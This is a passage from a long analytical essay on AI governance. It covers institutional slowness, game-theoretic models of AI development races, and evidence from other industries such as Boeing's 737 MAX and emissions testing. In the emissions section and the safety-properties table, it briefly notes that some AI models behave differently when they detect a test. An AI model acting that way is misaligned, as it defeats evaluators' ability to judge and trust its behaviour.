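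Some measures avoid the dilemma because they do not depend on changing the model. For example, a legislature can require sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders even after a model has spread beyond anyone's control. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its biology experts to imagine that AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. Their median estimate of the yearly epidemic risk in that case was 1.25%, falling to 0.4% if the law required this screening and AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaks (tricks that get around safeguards). These are opinions about a hypothetical case, from a group whose forecasts about AI had already been wrong.

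Institutions can also notice a warning in time and gradually stop treating it as one. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described this process in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), about the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber seals in the joints of its booster rockets had let hot gas escape. The design assumed that the gas would not damage the seals, but engineers had found erosion on one after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. They analysed it and concluded that the seals had a margin of safety, and flights continued. Later flights caused more damage, and each safe landing made it easier to accept. The night before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying. NASA's managers challenged their data, and the company's own managers withdrew the advice.

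Vaughan called this gradual shift in standards the normalisation of deviance. She concluded that the managers had mostly followed NASA's procedures. Each step had a review and a written justification, so nobody inside saw how far the standard had moved.

Anthropic's biological tests of its Mythos 5.2 model carry some of the same danger. Graders estimated that teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their results without the model, up from 8.4 days for the earlier Opus 5.5. Anthropic judged that the new model had not reached its second biology threshold. Mowshowitz agrees with that decision in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* but wants to know what higher number would have reached it. If reviewers mainly compare each model with the one before, a long series of modest gains may never look like a reason to stop. The parallel with Challenger is only partial, because NASA had physical evidence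 that its seals were not working as designed, whereas Anthropic's graders gave no team's work more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

### When slowness is a fault

Bennett Moses's objection to the image of a race applies to this whole sequence. If new technology creates particular legal problems rather than one general lag, it is more useful to ask which rule has failed, and for whom, than how far behind the law is. The Wisconsin Supreme Court's response to COMPAS supports that view. When a defendant challenged the tool's use in *State v. Loomis* (2016), the court set limits without needing a new statute. It let judges consult the tool but required written warnings about its limitations and barred judges from treating the score as decisive.

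Bennett Moses's approach gives a better diagnosis, but it does not remove the delays. Because COMPAS's method was secret, the Wisconsin court could not verify how it worked and could do little more than tell judges to be careful. Somebody still has to notice each problem and find the time and expertise to solve it. A general-purpose model can raise problems in medicine, hiring and weapons control in the same month, and the same few specialists are needed for all of them. If she is right, the best measure of lag is how long known problems go unsolved, which is hard to judge from the number of AI laws.

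The American policy analyst Adam Thierer goes further and defends slowness. In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) he argues that people should be free to try new technologies unless someone makes a compelling case that serious harm will follow. He thinks society can deal with most problems as they appear, through courts, competition and existing law. He credits this approach with the success of American internet companies after the 1990s, when lawmakers largely left online business alone. The laboratory trial gives him some support, because a legislator who trusted the virologists in 2025 might have restricted AI models over a benefit to novices that the trial then failed to find.

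Thierer's approach works best when people can repair the harm afterwards, and they can't do that with an epidemic. His exception for serious harm covers epidemics in principle, but someone has to argue for the exception in advance, and the developer often holds the evidence. Slow institutions are also slow to remove bad rules. The Delaney Clause stayed in force for decades after research had undermined it, so people who fear premature regulation have a reason to want legislatures that can correct their mistakes quickly.

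The value of a delay depends on what people do with the time. After vetoing California's first bill, Newsom asked a group of academics to study the subject. Their report appeared in June 2025, and in September he signed a narrower law that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The extra year gave the state a published analysis and a law that could be enacted, but the new law left out the outside audits in the original bill. It is open to dispute whether dropping them was an improvement that came from deliberation or a concession to industry.

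Enow, in *The 30-Day problem*, argues that slow democratic procedures often expose risks that hurried ones miss, and credits the EU's long negotiations with producing rules on bias, transparency and accountability. That is plausible, but the rules themselves do not show that the negotiations had to take so long. McIntosh defends a university working group that spends 14 months on an assessment policy, because its purpose is to decide carefully, but notes that a committee sees nothing between meetings. Unless someone keeps it informed, it may write a careful policy for models that are already out of date.

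One way to judge a delay is to ask whether the institution could have made the same decision equally well on the day the delay began. If it consulted the people affected, ran a trial or changed its mind in the meantime, it could not have, and the delay was useful. Time is wasted when a post at a testing institute sits vacant or a finished proposal waits for a committee's next meeting. Many delays include both useful and wasted time. Clearview's appeals addressed a real question about whether British data protection law applies to a foreign company that serves foreign police forces, but any months the case spent waiting for a hearing date did not help answer it.

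## How a race can make every competitor less careful: the formal models

Slow institutions would matter less if AI developers slowed down on their own whenever a risk appeared, but many people think competition prevents this. Game theorists study choices whose results depend on what others choose, and they can model how the same company would act with and without rivals. Their conclusions depend on their assumptions, so the models are only as useful for AI as those assumptions are realistic.

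### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a model that much later work builds on. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

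A team that wins with a working AI gets a payoff of 1. A disaster gives every team 0, including the one that caused it. If a rival wins safely, a team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. With e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and with e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. No team in the model wants a disaster, and all of them know the risk.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − d. It would then win and expect a payoff of about s − d, because that is its chance of avoiding a disaster. If it stays behind, it expects (1 − e)s. Overtaking does not pay as long as

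s − d ≤ (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s ≤ d/e.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, so it chooses

s = min(1, d/e).

Armstrong and his co-authors give this formula for the leader. When d/e is below 1, the follower settles at a safety level of s − d, and the leader would lose if it took any more precautions. Less safe outcomes can also be stable, but only if the follower is so reckless that it would regret its choice if it won.

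With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the formula gives the leader a safety level of 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster. If the leader chose 0.6 instead, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.4. Its expected payoff would then be nearly 0.4, compared with 0.3 for letting the leader win. When the leader chooses 0.4, the follower expects 0.2 either way, so it has no reason to overtake.

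| Lead d | Enmity e | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 100% |

Lower enmity or a longer lead removes the danger. The last row shows a complete race to the bottom. When the teams are level, either can win by being slightly less careful than the other, so they keep cutting precautions until neither takes any, and both get 0. If both had chosen full safety, each would have had an even chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.75.

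### More rivals and more information

To study races in general, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. A high μ means that skill counts for much more than cutting corners. With n teams, the average lead is μ/(n + 1), so it shrinks from a third of the range with two teams to a sixth with five. They also vary what the teams know. Setting μ = 2 and e = 1 in their formulas gives these chances of disaster:

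| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowing how rivals are doing can raise the risk, because a leader that sees a close competitor will cut its precautions even if both teams are highly capable. A team that knows only its own capability makes heavy cuts only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only when all the others are weak too. A team that knows neither its own capability nor its rivals' can't tell whether a small cut would change the result, so it has less reason to make one.

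In some cases, though, the risk is lower when capabilities are public. With two teams, μ = 0.5 and e = 0.5, it is 67% if everyone's capability is public and 78% if each team knows only its own. Extra teams can also lower the risk when capabilities are private and matter a great deal, because a weak team is then less likely to win. In 2013 Armstrong and his co-authors thought AI research was close to the case where no team knows any capability, even its own, because people knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Public benchmarks now show each developer roughly how capable its rivals' released systems are, but not their unreleased ones.

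In the original model, the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let the lower-scoring side win sometimes. They add a number m for how decisive a lead is. If one state's score is 0.1 higher than the other's, it wins 52% of the time at m = 1 and 88% of the time at m = 20. As m grows without limit, luck disappears and their model reproduces the formula min(1, d/e). They find that public information is riskier than private information only when small leads are very decisive. Otherwise, it mainly shows unequal rivals that they are far apart, so they compete less. The warning about openness in *Racing to the Precipice* therefore depends on the assumption that a slight lead decides the race.

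A longer lead may not always help either. Emery-Xu and his co-authors cite earlier work by Stafford and colleagues in which a larger gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of states deciding whether to deploy a technology before they know how to make it safe, partly explains why. A moderately hostile state that has fallen behind does not deploy the technology unless it catches up, but a more hostile one may deploy it while still behind.

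### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

Whether rivals could agree to be careful depends on what each would do if it trusted the other. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written while all three worked at OpenAI, reduce the problem to two companies that either develop responsibly or do not. The payoffs to one company might look like this, with numbers chosen for illustration:

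| | Rival is careful | Rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 3 | 0 |
| Company is careless | 4 | 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each company does better by being careless, whatever its rival does, so both end up with 1 when they could have had 3. Trust does not help in a single round, because a company that trusts its rival to be careful still does better by being careless itself.

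Now suppose that lawsuits and lost customers reduce the reward for exploiting a careful rival from 4 to 2. Each company then does best by matching its rival's choice. This is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. If a company thinks its rival will be careful with probability p, its expected reward is 3p for being careful and 2p + (1 − p) for being careless. Being careful is the better choice when p is above one half, so the outcome can now depend on whether the companies trust each other to be careful.

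Askell and colleagues list five things that make cooperation more likely. One is greater trust, and the other four each change one of the four payoffs in a way that favours care. They add that companies meet repeatedly and can retaliate, which makes a real-world prisoner's dilemma more like a stag hunt. They also admit that a choice between two options is too simple, because companies can be careful to different degrees, may neglect safety without meaning to, and may disagree about whether someone has broken an agreement.

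*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies the stag hunt to governments. It argues that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would be so dangerous that each side would prefer joint restraint even to winning. If so, restraint and racing are both stable outcomes, and the race is avoidable. This depends on how dangerous governments believe superintelligence is. A government that expects to control its own superintelligence may still see a prisoner's dilemma, and even one such government gives the others a reason to race.

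Fudenberg and Koh (2026) make this dependence on danger precise in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Two firms can change their speed at any moment, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If that risk is low, the firms cannot sustain a safe pace, because either would gain by racing. If it is high, it is no longer stable for both to race at full speed. In between, both racing and keeping a safe pace are stable, as in a stag hunt.

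In one example, safety research advances at half the maximum speed of development, and the risk lies in the middle range. If two firms are level, each gets a payoff of 0.40 when both keep to the safe pace and 0.34 when both race. But if one firm has a small lead and its rival will race regardless, the leader gets 0.340 by slowing down for a while and 0.345 by racing. This small difference is enough to keep the leader racing, even though the result is worse for both firms.

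Information has the opposite effect here from the one in *Racing to the Precipice*. If firms can hide new models for a while, one of them can build up a lead before its rival responds. In the middle range of risk, pacing may survive only if the delay between internal progress and public release is short. At high enough risk, pacing survives any delay, because neither firm wants to race even in secret. The two models differ on information because Armstrong's teams choose their level of safety once, so learning about a rival can only change that choice, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can watch each other and retaliate. The later model is more realistic on this point, since AI developers do change their plans as they learn about competitors.

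### How much speed safety costs

In Armstrong's model, each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let this loss of speed vary and call it a safety tax. Developers divide their computing power between performance and safety. Computing power devoted to safety lowers the chance of a disaster, but higher performance raises it, at a rate denoted θ.

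Suppose the chance of avoiding a disaster is 90%, or odds of nine to one, and that safety and performance each grow with the square root of the computing power used for them. The effect of doubling the computing power used for both depends on θ, which measures how much harder it is to make a stronger model safe. If θ = 0, the odds improve to 12.7 to one, or 93%. If θ = 2, they worsen to 6.4 to one, or 86%. Cheaper computing can therefore make AI safer or more dangerous. Jensen and his co-authors note that much less research exists on how safety scales with computing power than on how performance does.

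The tax can even be negative. Few people would buy a self-driving car that was fast but often crashed, so its maker gains from making it safe. The same may be true of making an AI assistant that handles a company's accounts reliable. A developer is less likely to gain from preventing its model from helping a criminal attack a hospital, because the customer who pays for the model is not the one who suffers. Askell and her co-authors point out that customers also find it hard to judge how safe an AI model is, which makes it hard for them to pay more for a safer one.

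A government might try to help by subsidising the most cautious developer. Jensen and colleagues find that a sufficiently large subsidy to one developer makes a disaster very unlikely, because its competitors can no longer keep up, leaving it free to concentrate on safety. A small subsidy can make the outcome less safe, and often does if the developer is only slightly more cautious than its rivals. In general, bringing rivals closer together gives them more reason to cut corners. The large subsidy would work by creating a near-monopoly, which has dangers that the model leaves out.

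Faster development may also reduce safety even if spending on safety stays the same. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) observes that researchers use current models to study how to make later ones safe. If developers replace their models twice as quickly, researchers have half as long to learn from each one. But *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) cites a model by Trammell and Aschenbrenner in which faster progress lowers the total risk, because staying at the current level of technology is also dangerous. If today's AI exposes people to attacks and better AI would help stop them, a delay prolongs the exposure. Slowing down reduces the total risk only if people learn enough in the extra time to outweigh the added exposure.

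### Whether there is a single winner

The original model also assumes that one team finishes first and takes the prize. Askell and her co-authors doubt that a race in AI has to end this way. Companies might keep competing for a lead that never becomes permanent. Being second also has advantages, because a follower can copy the leader's research, learn what customers want and wait until the rules are clearer. Companies have less reason to cut corners if being first is worth little.

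*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much this matters in a model of three companies. Each decides how much of its computing power to use for making AI more capable. Developing it early improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe caused by any one company would ruin all three. Gan assumes that a race at full speed would take 18 months and carry a 75% chance of catastrophe. These figures come from a published scenario, and Gan uses them as an illustration, not a forecast.

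| Companies and rules | Months | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 18 | 75% |
| Three companies, speed half as decisive for the prize | 29 | 49% |
| Three companies, speed irrelevant to the prize | 55 | 12% |
| Three companies under one common rule | 69 | 6% |
| Two companies racing | 28 | 53% |
| Four or five companies racing | 15 | 81% |

To explain the haste, Gan calculates how much an extra month of delay must reduce the total hazard (the monthly risks added together) before a company accepts it. When all three companies follow a common rule, the required reduction is 0.0025, which reflects ordinary impatience for profits. A racing company requires 0.083, or 33 times as much. Ignoring the danger to the other two companies adds 0.005, and fear of losing the prize adds 0.075.

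These figures are less informative than they look. Gan set how strongly the prize depends on speed so that racing companies would put half their computing power into research, and the large effect of the prize partly reflects that choice. The share of the risk attributed to the prize also depends on the order of the calculation. If companies first count the full danger of their own research but still compete for the prize, the risk falls from 75% to 33%, and the prize explains only about 39% of the difference in risk between racing and a common rule. The model does show that competing for the prize and undercounting the danger reinforce each other, because a company that counts only a third of the danger gives more weight to every advantage of speed.

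One company's restraint achieves much less than the same restraint by all three, which is close to the reason Anthropic gave for dropping its promise to pause. Gan finds that when one of three nearly equal companies holds back, its rivals slow down a little if the prize is worth more than three times what each company has without it, and speed up if it is worth less. If every company had to raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall from 75% to 54%, but the companies would also race faster, which would undo part of the benefit.

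More surprisingly, companies in the model slow to the common pace if they all publish their capability research immediately, because nobody can then get ahead and each company's work moves everyone closer to the danger. In practice, companies would publish late or keep their best ideas private, and foreign rivals would read what they published.

### How long the race lasts, and how people play it

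The distance to the prize also matters. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses evolutionary game theory, in which players copy strategies that seem to work instead of calculating the best move. In the model, unsafe developers advance v times as fast as safe ones but lose everything with probability q. When the prize is large and close, three situations are possible.

If all developers are unsafe, they reach the prize v times as quickly as if all were safe, but they lose it with probability q. On average, this leaves them worse off when v(1 − q) is below 1, which means q is above 1 − 1/v. But an unsafe developer that meets a safe one wins the whole prize, whereas two equally fast developers share it. This makes being unsafe more tempting, so safe behaviour spreads only when q is above 1 − 1/(3v). With v = 1.5, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, developers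 would all be better off safe, but unsafe behaviour spreads. Above 78%, safe behaviour spreads without a rule. A rule that forced developers to be safe would make them worse off if the risk were below 33%.

When the prize is far away, ordinary profits along the way matter more and safe strategies do much better. Some developers may even be too careful for their own good. Han and colleagues conclude that before regulators intervene, they need to know how long a race will last. But the paper measures welfare by the players' average payoff, which leaves out people outside the race. If an accident would harm those people, rules would be justified at lower risks than the model suggests.

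*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment on whether people behave like the players in these models. The researchers paired volunteers for a race of at least five rounds. In each round, a safe choice moved a player one step forward and an unsafe choice moved them one and a half. Unsafe choices also paid more immediately but raised the player's own risk of a setback, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

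The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. People were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns among 338 participants. The odds that a player would choose unsafely were about 1.8 times as high after an opponent's unsafe choice. Players who were ahead tended to be more careful than those who were behind, as in Armstrong's model, but this result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another.

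The reaction to opponents is the stronger finding, and it fits the idea that people become less careful when they see others being careless. But every participant was in a race, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have been more careful without one. The setbacks also hurt only the player who took the risk, so the game left out the central problem in AI, which is that a company may risk other people's safety.

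### Whether belief in a race creates one

In a stag hunt, a company that believes its rivals are racing has a good reason to race, and when it does, it gives them the same reason. Talk of a race can therefore help to start one. In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) consider the dangers of both the language of racing and an actual race, including neglect of safety and a greater risk of conflict. They look for ways to describe AI development that would encourage cooperation. They also acknowledge that some competition was real, since research groups were competing for scarce talent and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI.

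During the Cold War, a mistaken belief about Soviet missiles contributed to a large American build-up. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about his country's missile production, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. As Emery-Xu and colleagues recount, the United States built up its own missiles quickly. By 1961, when it discovered the mistake, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The false belief cannot explain the whole build-up, because the United States kept building after 1961 and had more than 1,000 by 1965.

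Assumptions about motives can have a similar effect. Askell and her co-authors analyse companies as if they cared only about profit, but warn that treating companies this way can be self-fulfilling. A company that thinks its rivals care only about profit will not offer to cooperate, and its rivals will take that as evidence that it cares only about profit too.

Changing people's beliefs would not be enough in a prisoner's dilemma, where a company that learns its rivals are careful has more to gain by cheating. Outsiders cannot easily tell which game AI developers are in. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon expressed support, while critics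 warned that government intervention might mainly protect established companies.

One would expect such statements in either game, because rivals in both would prefer joint restraint to a race. If one company could verify that the others had slowed down, it would slow down too in a stag hunt but try to get ahead in a prisoner's dilemma.

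## What other industries show about competition and care

Because nobody can observe how AI would have developed with fewer companies, this section draws on studies that compare laboratories, garages and hospitals facing more competition with those facing less. Competition lowered quality in some of these studies and raised it in others, and the differences between them help predict which precautions AI developers are most likely to neglect.

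### Races and lenient tests

The closest match to AI research is structural biology, where scientists work out the shapes of proteins and the first team to publish gets most of the credit. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied 20,434 protein structures in a public database that records how well each structure fits the experimental data. They predicted how often other scientists would cite each result, using facts known before the project began, such as how many papers already discussed the protein. They compared projects at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with projects at the 10th.

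About 6% of the low-potential projects ended up in a race between teams, and the rate was 3.8 percentage points higher for the high-potential ones. Teams finished the high-potential projects two and a half months sooner, on work that typically took 1.8 years, and the resulting structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. On a bell curve, a drop of that size moves a structure from the middle of the field to the bottom quarter.

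Difficulty seems to explain only a small part of why work on important proteins was of lower quality. Controlling for a protein's size, which is a good predictor of how hard it is to solve, reduced the difference in quality by only about a tenth. Among projects led by the same scientist, a difference in quality of about 0.5 standard deviations remained, but the difference in speed was no longer statistically significant. The link between potential and poor quality was weaker in publicly funded groups whose mission is to fill gaps in the database and who care less about publishing first. In a separate survey experiment, scientists said they would work faster and run fewer quality checks on a very competitive project.

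The penalty for losing these races is fairly mild. Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that beaten teams were only 2.6% less likely to publish. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* suggests that scientific rivals may be able to restrain themselves, while commercial rivals rarely do. The protein data cast doubt on the claim about scientists, and AI developers compete for far more money. Biologists' mistakes are also easier to repair. Later teams eventually recovered most of the lost quality, at about $120,000 for each new experiment. An AI developer can fix a model after release, but can't undo an attack someone has already used it to carry out.

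Companies may also relax a standard because their customers want them to. In New York State, private garages test cars' emissions at a price the state fixes, so they cannot attract drivers by charging less. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 facilities between 2007 and 2010. About 93% of cars passed. One more competitor within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by about 0.07 percentage points, so roughly one in every 100 cars that should have failed passed instead.

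The result held after controls for mileage, model and neighbourhood. Facilities that test only their owners' fleets, and so have no customers to lose, did not become more lenient when there were more garages nearby. Competition had the largest effect on cars whose results are easiest to manipulate, for instance by erasing fault codes shortly before the test. New garages were especially lenient. They had a reason to pass cars, since a driver whose car failed was 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year.

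The effect is small compared with the total amount of cheating. Earlier research, mostly on an older kind of test, estimated that garages fraudulently passed between 20% and 50% of cars that should have failed. Most of this cheating would probably continue if garages had one fewer rival nearby, because even a garage with little competition wants its customers to come back.

Carmakers have cheated on emissions too. Volkswagen installed devices that could detect when a car was being tested and change how it ran. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research that links such cheating to fiercer competition, measured by a company's market share and the number of similar cars a buyer could choose. Some AI models also behave differently when they detect a test, and this can happen without anyone building it in.

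### Whether competition corrupts people in general

The evidence on credit ratings is more disputed. A rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors rely on the rating, but the borrower usually pays for it. Moody's and Standard & Poor's long dominated the business, until a third agency, Fitch, expanded. Fitch's share of corporate ratings in the median industry rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) uses differences in Fitch's growth across industries to estimate how competition affected the two older agencies.

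Where Fitch's market share was one standard deviation higher, about one firm in five had a rating one step better. With controls for each firm and its finances, the estimate fell to about one in nine and was only weakly significant. Ratings also became worse at predicting default. Firms with a speculative rating were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as firms with an investment-grade rating when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high.

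However, Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, controlled for unobserved differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings. The effect may also depend on which agency gains market share. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers ratings of governments from 2000 to 2016, found that the two older agencies gave higher ratings after Fitch gained share but lower ratings after DBRS, a smaller agency, gained share. Pressure from regulators weakened any tendency to inflate ratings.

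External evaluators of AI could face the same conflict of interest as rating agencies if developers paid them and could choose among them. Becker and Milbourn contrast rating agencies with stock analysts, whose work Hong and Kacperczyk found to improve with competition. Investors pay the analysts indirectly and soon learn whether a forecast was right, whereas a bond may not come due for 20 years. An evaluator's judgement that a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe is more like a bond rating, because years without a catastrophe would do little to confirm it.

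All these studies concern particular markets. *Competition and moral behavior* (Huber, Dreber and colleagues, 2023) tested whether competition makes people behave worse in general. Forty-five research teams each designed an experiment, and 18,123 participants were randomly assigned among them. Every experiment had one group that competed and one that did not, and most measured cheating, donations to charity or generosity to other participants. On average, competition made behaviour worse by about 0.09 standard deviations. This effect is very small, since a random person from a competing group would behave worse than one from a comparison group about 52% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

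The results also varied widely between designs. If the true effects follow a bell curve with the average and spread that Huber and colleagues estimated, competition would improve behaviour in about 30% of such experiments, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that competition generally corrupts people. The much larger effect in structural biology is probably due more to what competition rewards in that field than to competition itself.

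### Hospitals that got worse, then better

In England, competition between hospitals seems to have harmed patients in one period and helped them in another. In 1991 the government introduced an internal market in which public hospitals competed for contracts to treat patients. It promoted competition until 1995, played it down from 1996 and discouraged it after 1997. In *Competition and quality*, Propper, Burgess and Gossage used these changes to compare hospitals with many rivals to hospitals with few. In the working paper, they counted rivals within a 30-minute drive and measured quality by the death rate from heart attacks.

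Where competition between hospitals was stronger, more heart attack patients died, but waiting times fell. Hospitals competed mainly on price, and the health authorities and doctors who bought their services could see how long patients waited but had little information about the quality of treatment.

Bloom, Propper and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Competition on Management Quality*, studied a later period and found the opposite. Governments rarely close a hospital where they expect a tight election, so some areas had more hospitals for reasons unrelated to how good the hospitals were. Using this difference, they estimated that one additional rival raised the quality of a hospital's management by 0.4 standard deviations and survival after emergency heart attacks by 9.7%.

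By the mid-2000s, when researchers surveyed managers, the government was paying hospitals a fixed price for each treatment and publishing more about their performance. A hospital could no longer attract patients by charging less. National Elf Service, a site that reviews health research, points out that competition can then improve hospitals only if patients can judge quality and choose accordingly. People having a heart attack seldom choose their hospital, so their survival probably reflects how well the whole hospital is run. Prices and information both changed between the two periods, so we cannot credit information alone. But fixed prices cannot be the whole explanation either, since New York fixed the price of emissions tests and competition still made the tests worse.

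### What AI customers can see

Competition is most likely to improve quality when buyers can see it and are the ones who suffer if it is poor. If buyers can't see quality, a company can cut it without losing sales. If the harm falls on other people, buyers may even prefer the company that cuts it. Drivers in New York, for example, could see whether their cars had passed the emissions test, but they wanted a lenient test, and other people breathed most of the exhaust.

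Some of the safety properties of an AI model meet both conditions, but several of the most important ones do not:

| Property | Can customers see it? | Who suffers if it is poor? |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability in everyday work | Mostly, through use | Mainly the customer |
| Protection of customers' data | Often only after a leak | The customer and the people in the data |
| Refusal to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons | Partly, mainly when it refuses a legitimate request | Mostly other people |
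| Protection of the model's weights from theft | No | The developer and other people |
| Good behaviour when it does not detect a test | Rarely | The customer and other people |

Competition should help most with reliability. Customers also want their data to be safe, so published inspection results could help them choose, as information about hospitals may have helped patients.

Safeguards against misuse are more like the emissions test. A programmer who wants help finding flaws in software may be annoyed when a model refuses and switch to a less strict one. The comparison is imperfect because a bank that buys AI services is also a likely target for hackers, and a developer whose model was used in a notorious attack could lose customers everywhere. But better information alone would not remove the problem, because many customers would use it to find the more permissive model. Liability or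 regulation can make the developer bear more of the harm.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Investigators could read Boeing's internal documents, so it is possible to trace how competitive pressure affected a series of safety decisions. The fullest account is the report that the majority staff of the US House transportation committee published in September 2020.

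In December 2010 Boeing's main rival, Airbus, announced the A320neo, a more fuel-efficient version of its best-selling aircraft. Boeing had been considering an entirely new plane, which would have taken years longer to develop than an updated 737. In July 2011 American Airlines ordered 260 aircraft from Airbus and 100 updated 737s from Boeing, which had not yet formally decided to build them. Boeing's board approved the updated plane, the 737 MAX, the following month.

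The Boeing 737 MAX's larger engines sat higher and further forward than the old ones, which changed how the plane handled in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. In the final design, MCAS relied on a single sensor, so a fault in that sensor could trigger it.

Boeing had also promised airlines that pilots who flew the older 737 would not need expensive simulator training for the MAX. It agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per plane if its pilots did need that training. Minutes of a 2013 meeting show that employees worried regulators might demand more testing and training if they presented MCAS as a new function. They proposed describing it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system.

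By then Boeing had evidence of the danger. In a 2012 simulator session, one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. In 2016 the company made MCAS more powerful and extended it to lower speeds. It also asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the officials who agreed did not know that the system had been expanded.

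The FAA had delegated much of its checking to Boeing employees acting on its behalf. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents reported undue pressure. Homeland Security Newswire cites the 737 MAX as a precedent for self-regulation failing under competition. The MAX was only partly a case of self-regulation, because the FAA had legal power over the plane but depended on Boeing for information.

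In both crashes, a faulty reading from one sensor caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix there might be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, but it let the planes keep flying. Regulators around the world grounded them only after the second crash.

The House investigators concluded that pressure to compete with Airbus had led Boeing to cut costs and protect its schedule. They could not show that Boeing would have used two sensors if Airbus had not existed, since a monopolist also has reason to save money. Indonesia's investigators identified nine contributing factors in the first crash, and some had nothing to do with competition, such as a badly calibrated replacement sensor and poor maintenance records. The link to competition is strongest for the decision to update the 737 and the effort to avoid new training,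 because Boeing committed to both while competing with Airbus for sales.

Airlines could easily compare fuel bills and training costs, but they could not see how MCAS worked, and their passengers and crews suffered the worst harm. Boeing itself eventually lost more than $20 billion. The prospect of such losses should have been a strong reason for care, yet employees under pressure to meet a deadline did not act as if they expected them. AI developers face the same temptation to describe a new capability as a small extension of an old one, because a new one may require more tests. But aviation has flight recorders and independent crash investigators, who established the cause within months. It may be much harder to find out how an AI model contributed to harm.

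### Self-regulation without penalties

If competition weakens care, companies could agree on common standards and hold one another to them. The American chemical industry tried this in 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care, after a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, in 1984 killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Nash, who studied trade associations' environmental codes, found that such codes emerge in industries that the public sees as unsafe or untrustworthy. The main trade association required its members to adopt management practices for health, safety and the environment, but for more than a decade the programme had no outside certification and no penalties for members that performed badly.

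Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, explains why this is a weak arrangement. When one company has an accident, the public blames the others too, so they all benefit if everyone is careful. But each company can benefit from the shared reputation while leaving the others to pay for the precautions. Such programmes also attract companies with poor records, because those companies have the most to gain from the programme's good name.

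*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared the toxic emissions of the programme's members and non-members. Companies that polluted more for their size and line of business were more likely to join. After joining, they did not improve faster than non-members, and some estimates suggested they improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions.

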